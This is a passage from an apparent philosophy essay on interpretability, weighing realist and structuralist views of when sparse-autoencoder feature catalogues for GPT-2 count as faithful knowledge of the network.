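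Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic about finding a correct explanation. They argue that a trained network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the computations it performs on its learned representations. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the network's own. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find the right representations. Their test also can't distinguish between dictionaries that reproduce the activations equally well but list different features, so choosing between them would require another standard, such as how briefly each explanation describes the network.

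The two views can be combined. There may be several useful levels of description, with better and worse lists of features at each level. "Music" and "Jazz" can both belong in the catalogue, while a feature that appears in one of 96 runs and has almost no effect on the network probably doesn't.

### When an entry counts as knowledge

Someone who believes that features have hidden natures can accept a catalogue as knowledge if its claims about relations are true. On this view, an entry describes a role and leaves open the nature of whatever fills it. They should still object if an entry describes the role wrongly, which can happen because of absorption, since a false claim about which texts activate a feature is false whatever the feature's nature is.

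Psillos would ask for more evidence but also claim more. His usual test is whether a feature helps explain what the network does. There is a good case that most of the stable features in GPT-2 pass, because removing them as a group harms the model's predictions. On his view, a correct catalogue entry for such a feature would tell us something about its nature even if the entry were incomplete, just as physicists knew something about mass before Einstein.

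The structuralist has the strictest requirement for an entry. If a feature is nothing beyond its relations, its entry has to record relations that belong to the network, not just to one run of an autoencoder. An angle that changes with the dictionary's size fails this test, but a set of activating texts that recurs across seeds and sizes is more likely to pass. For unstable features, the structuralist may have to catalogue the region they share instead of the individual features. This resembles Ladyman's argument for believing in structure instead of individual particles. The GPT-2 experiments illustrate that argument better than the swapped networks did, because the region recurs across runs while the individual directions inside it do not.
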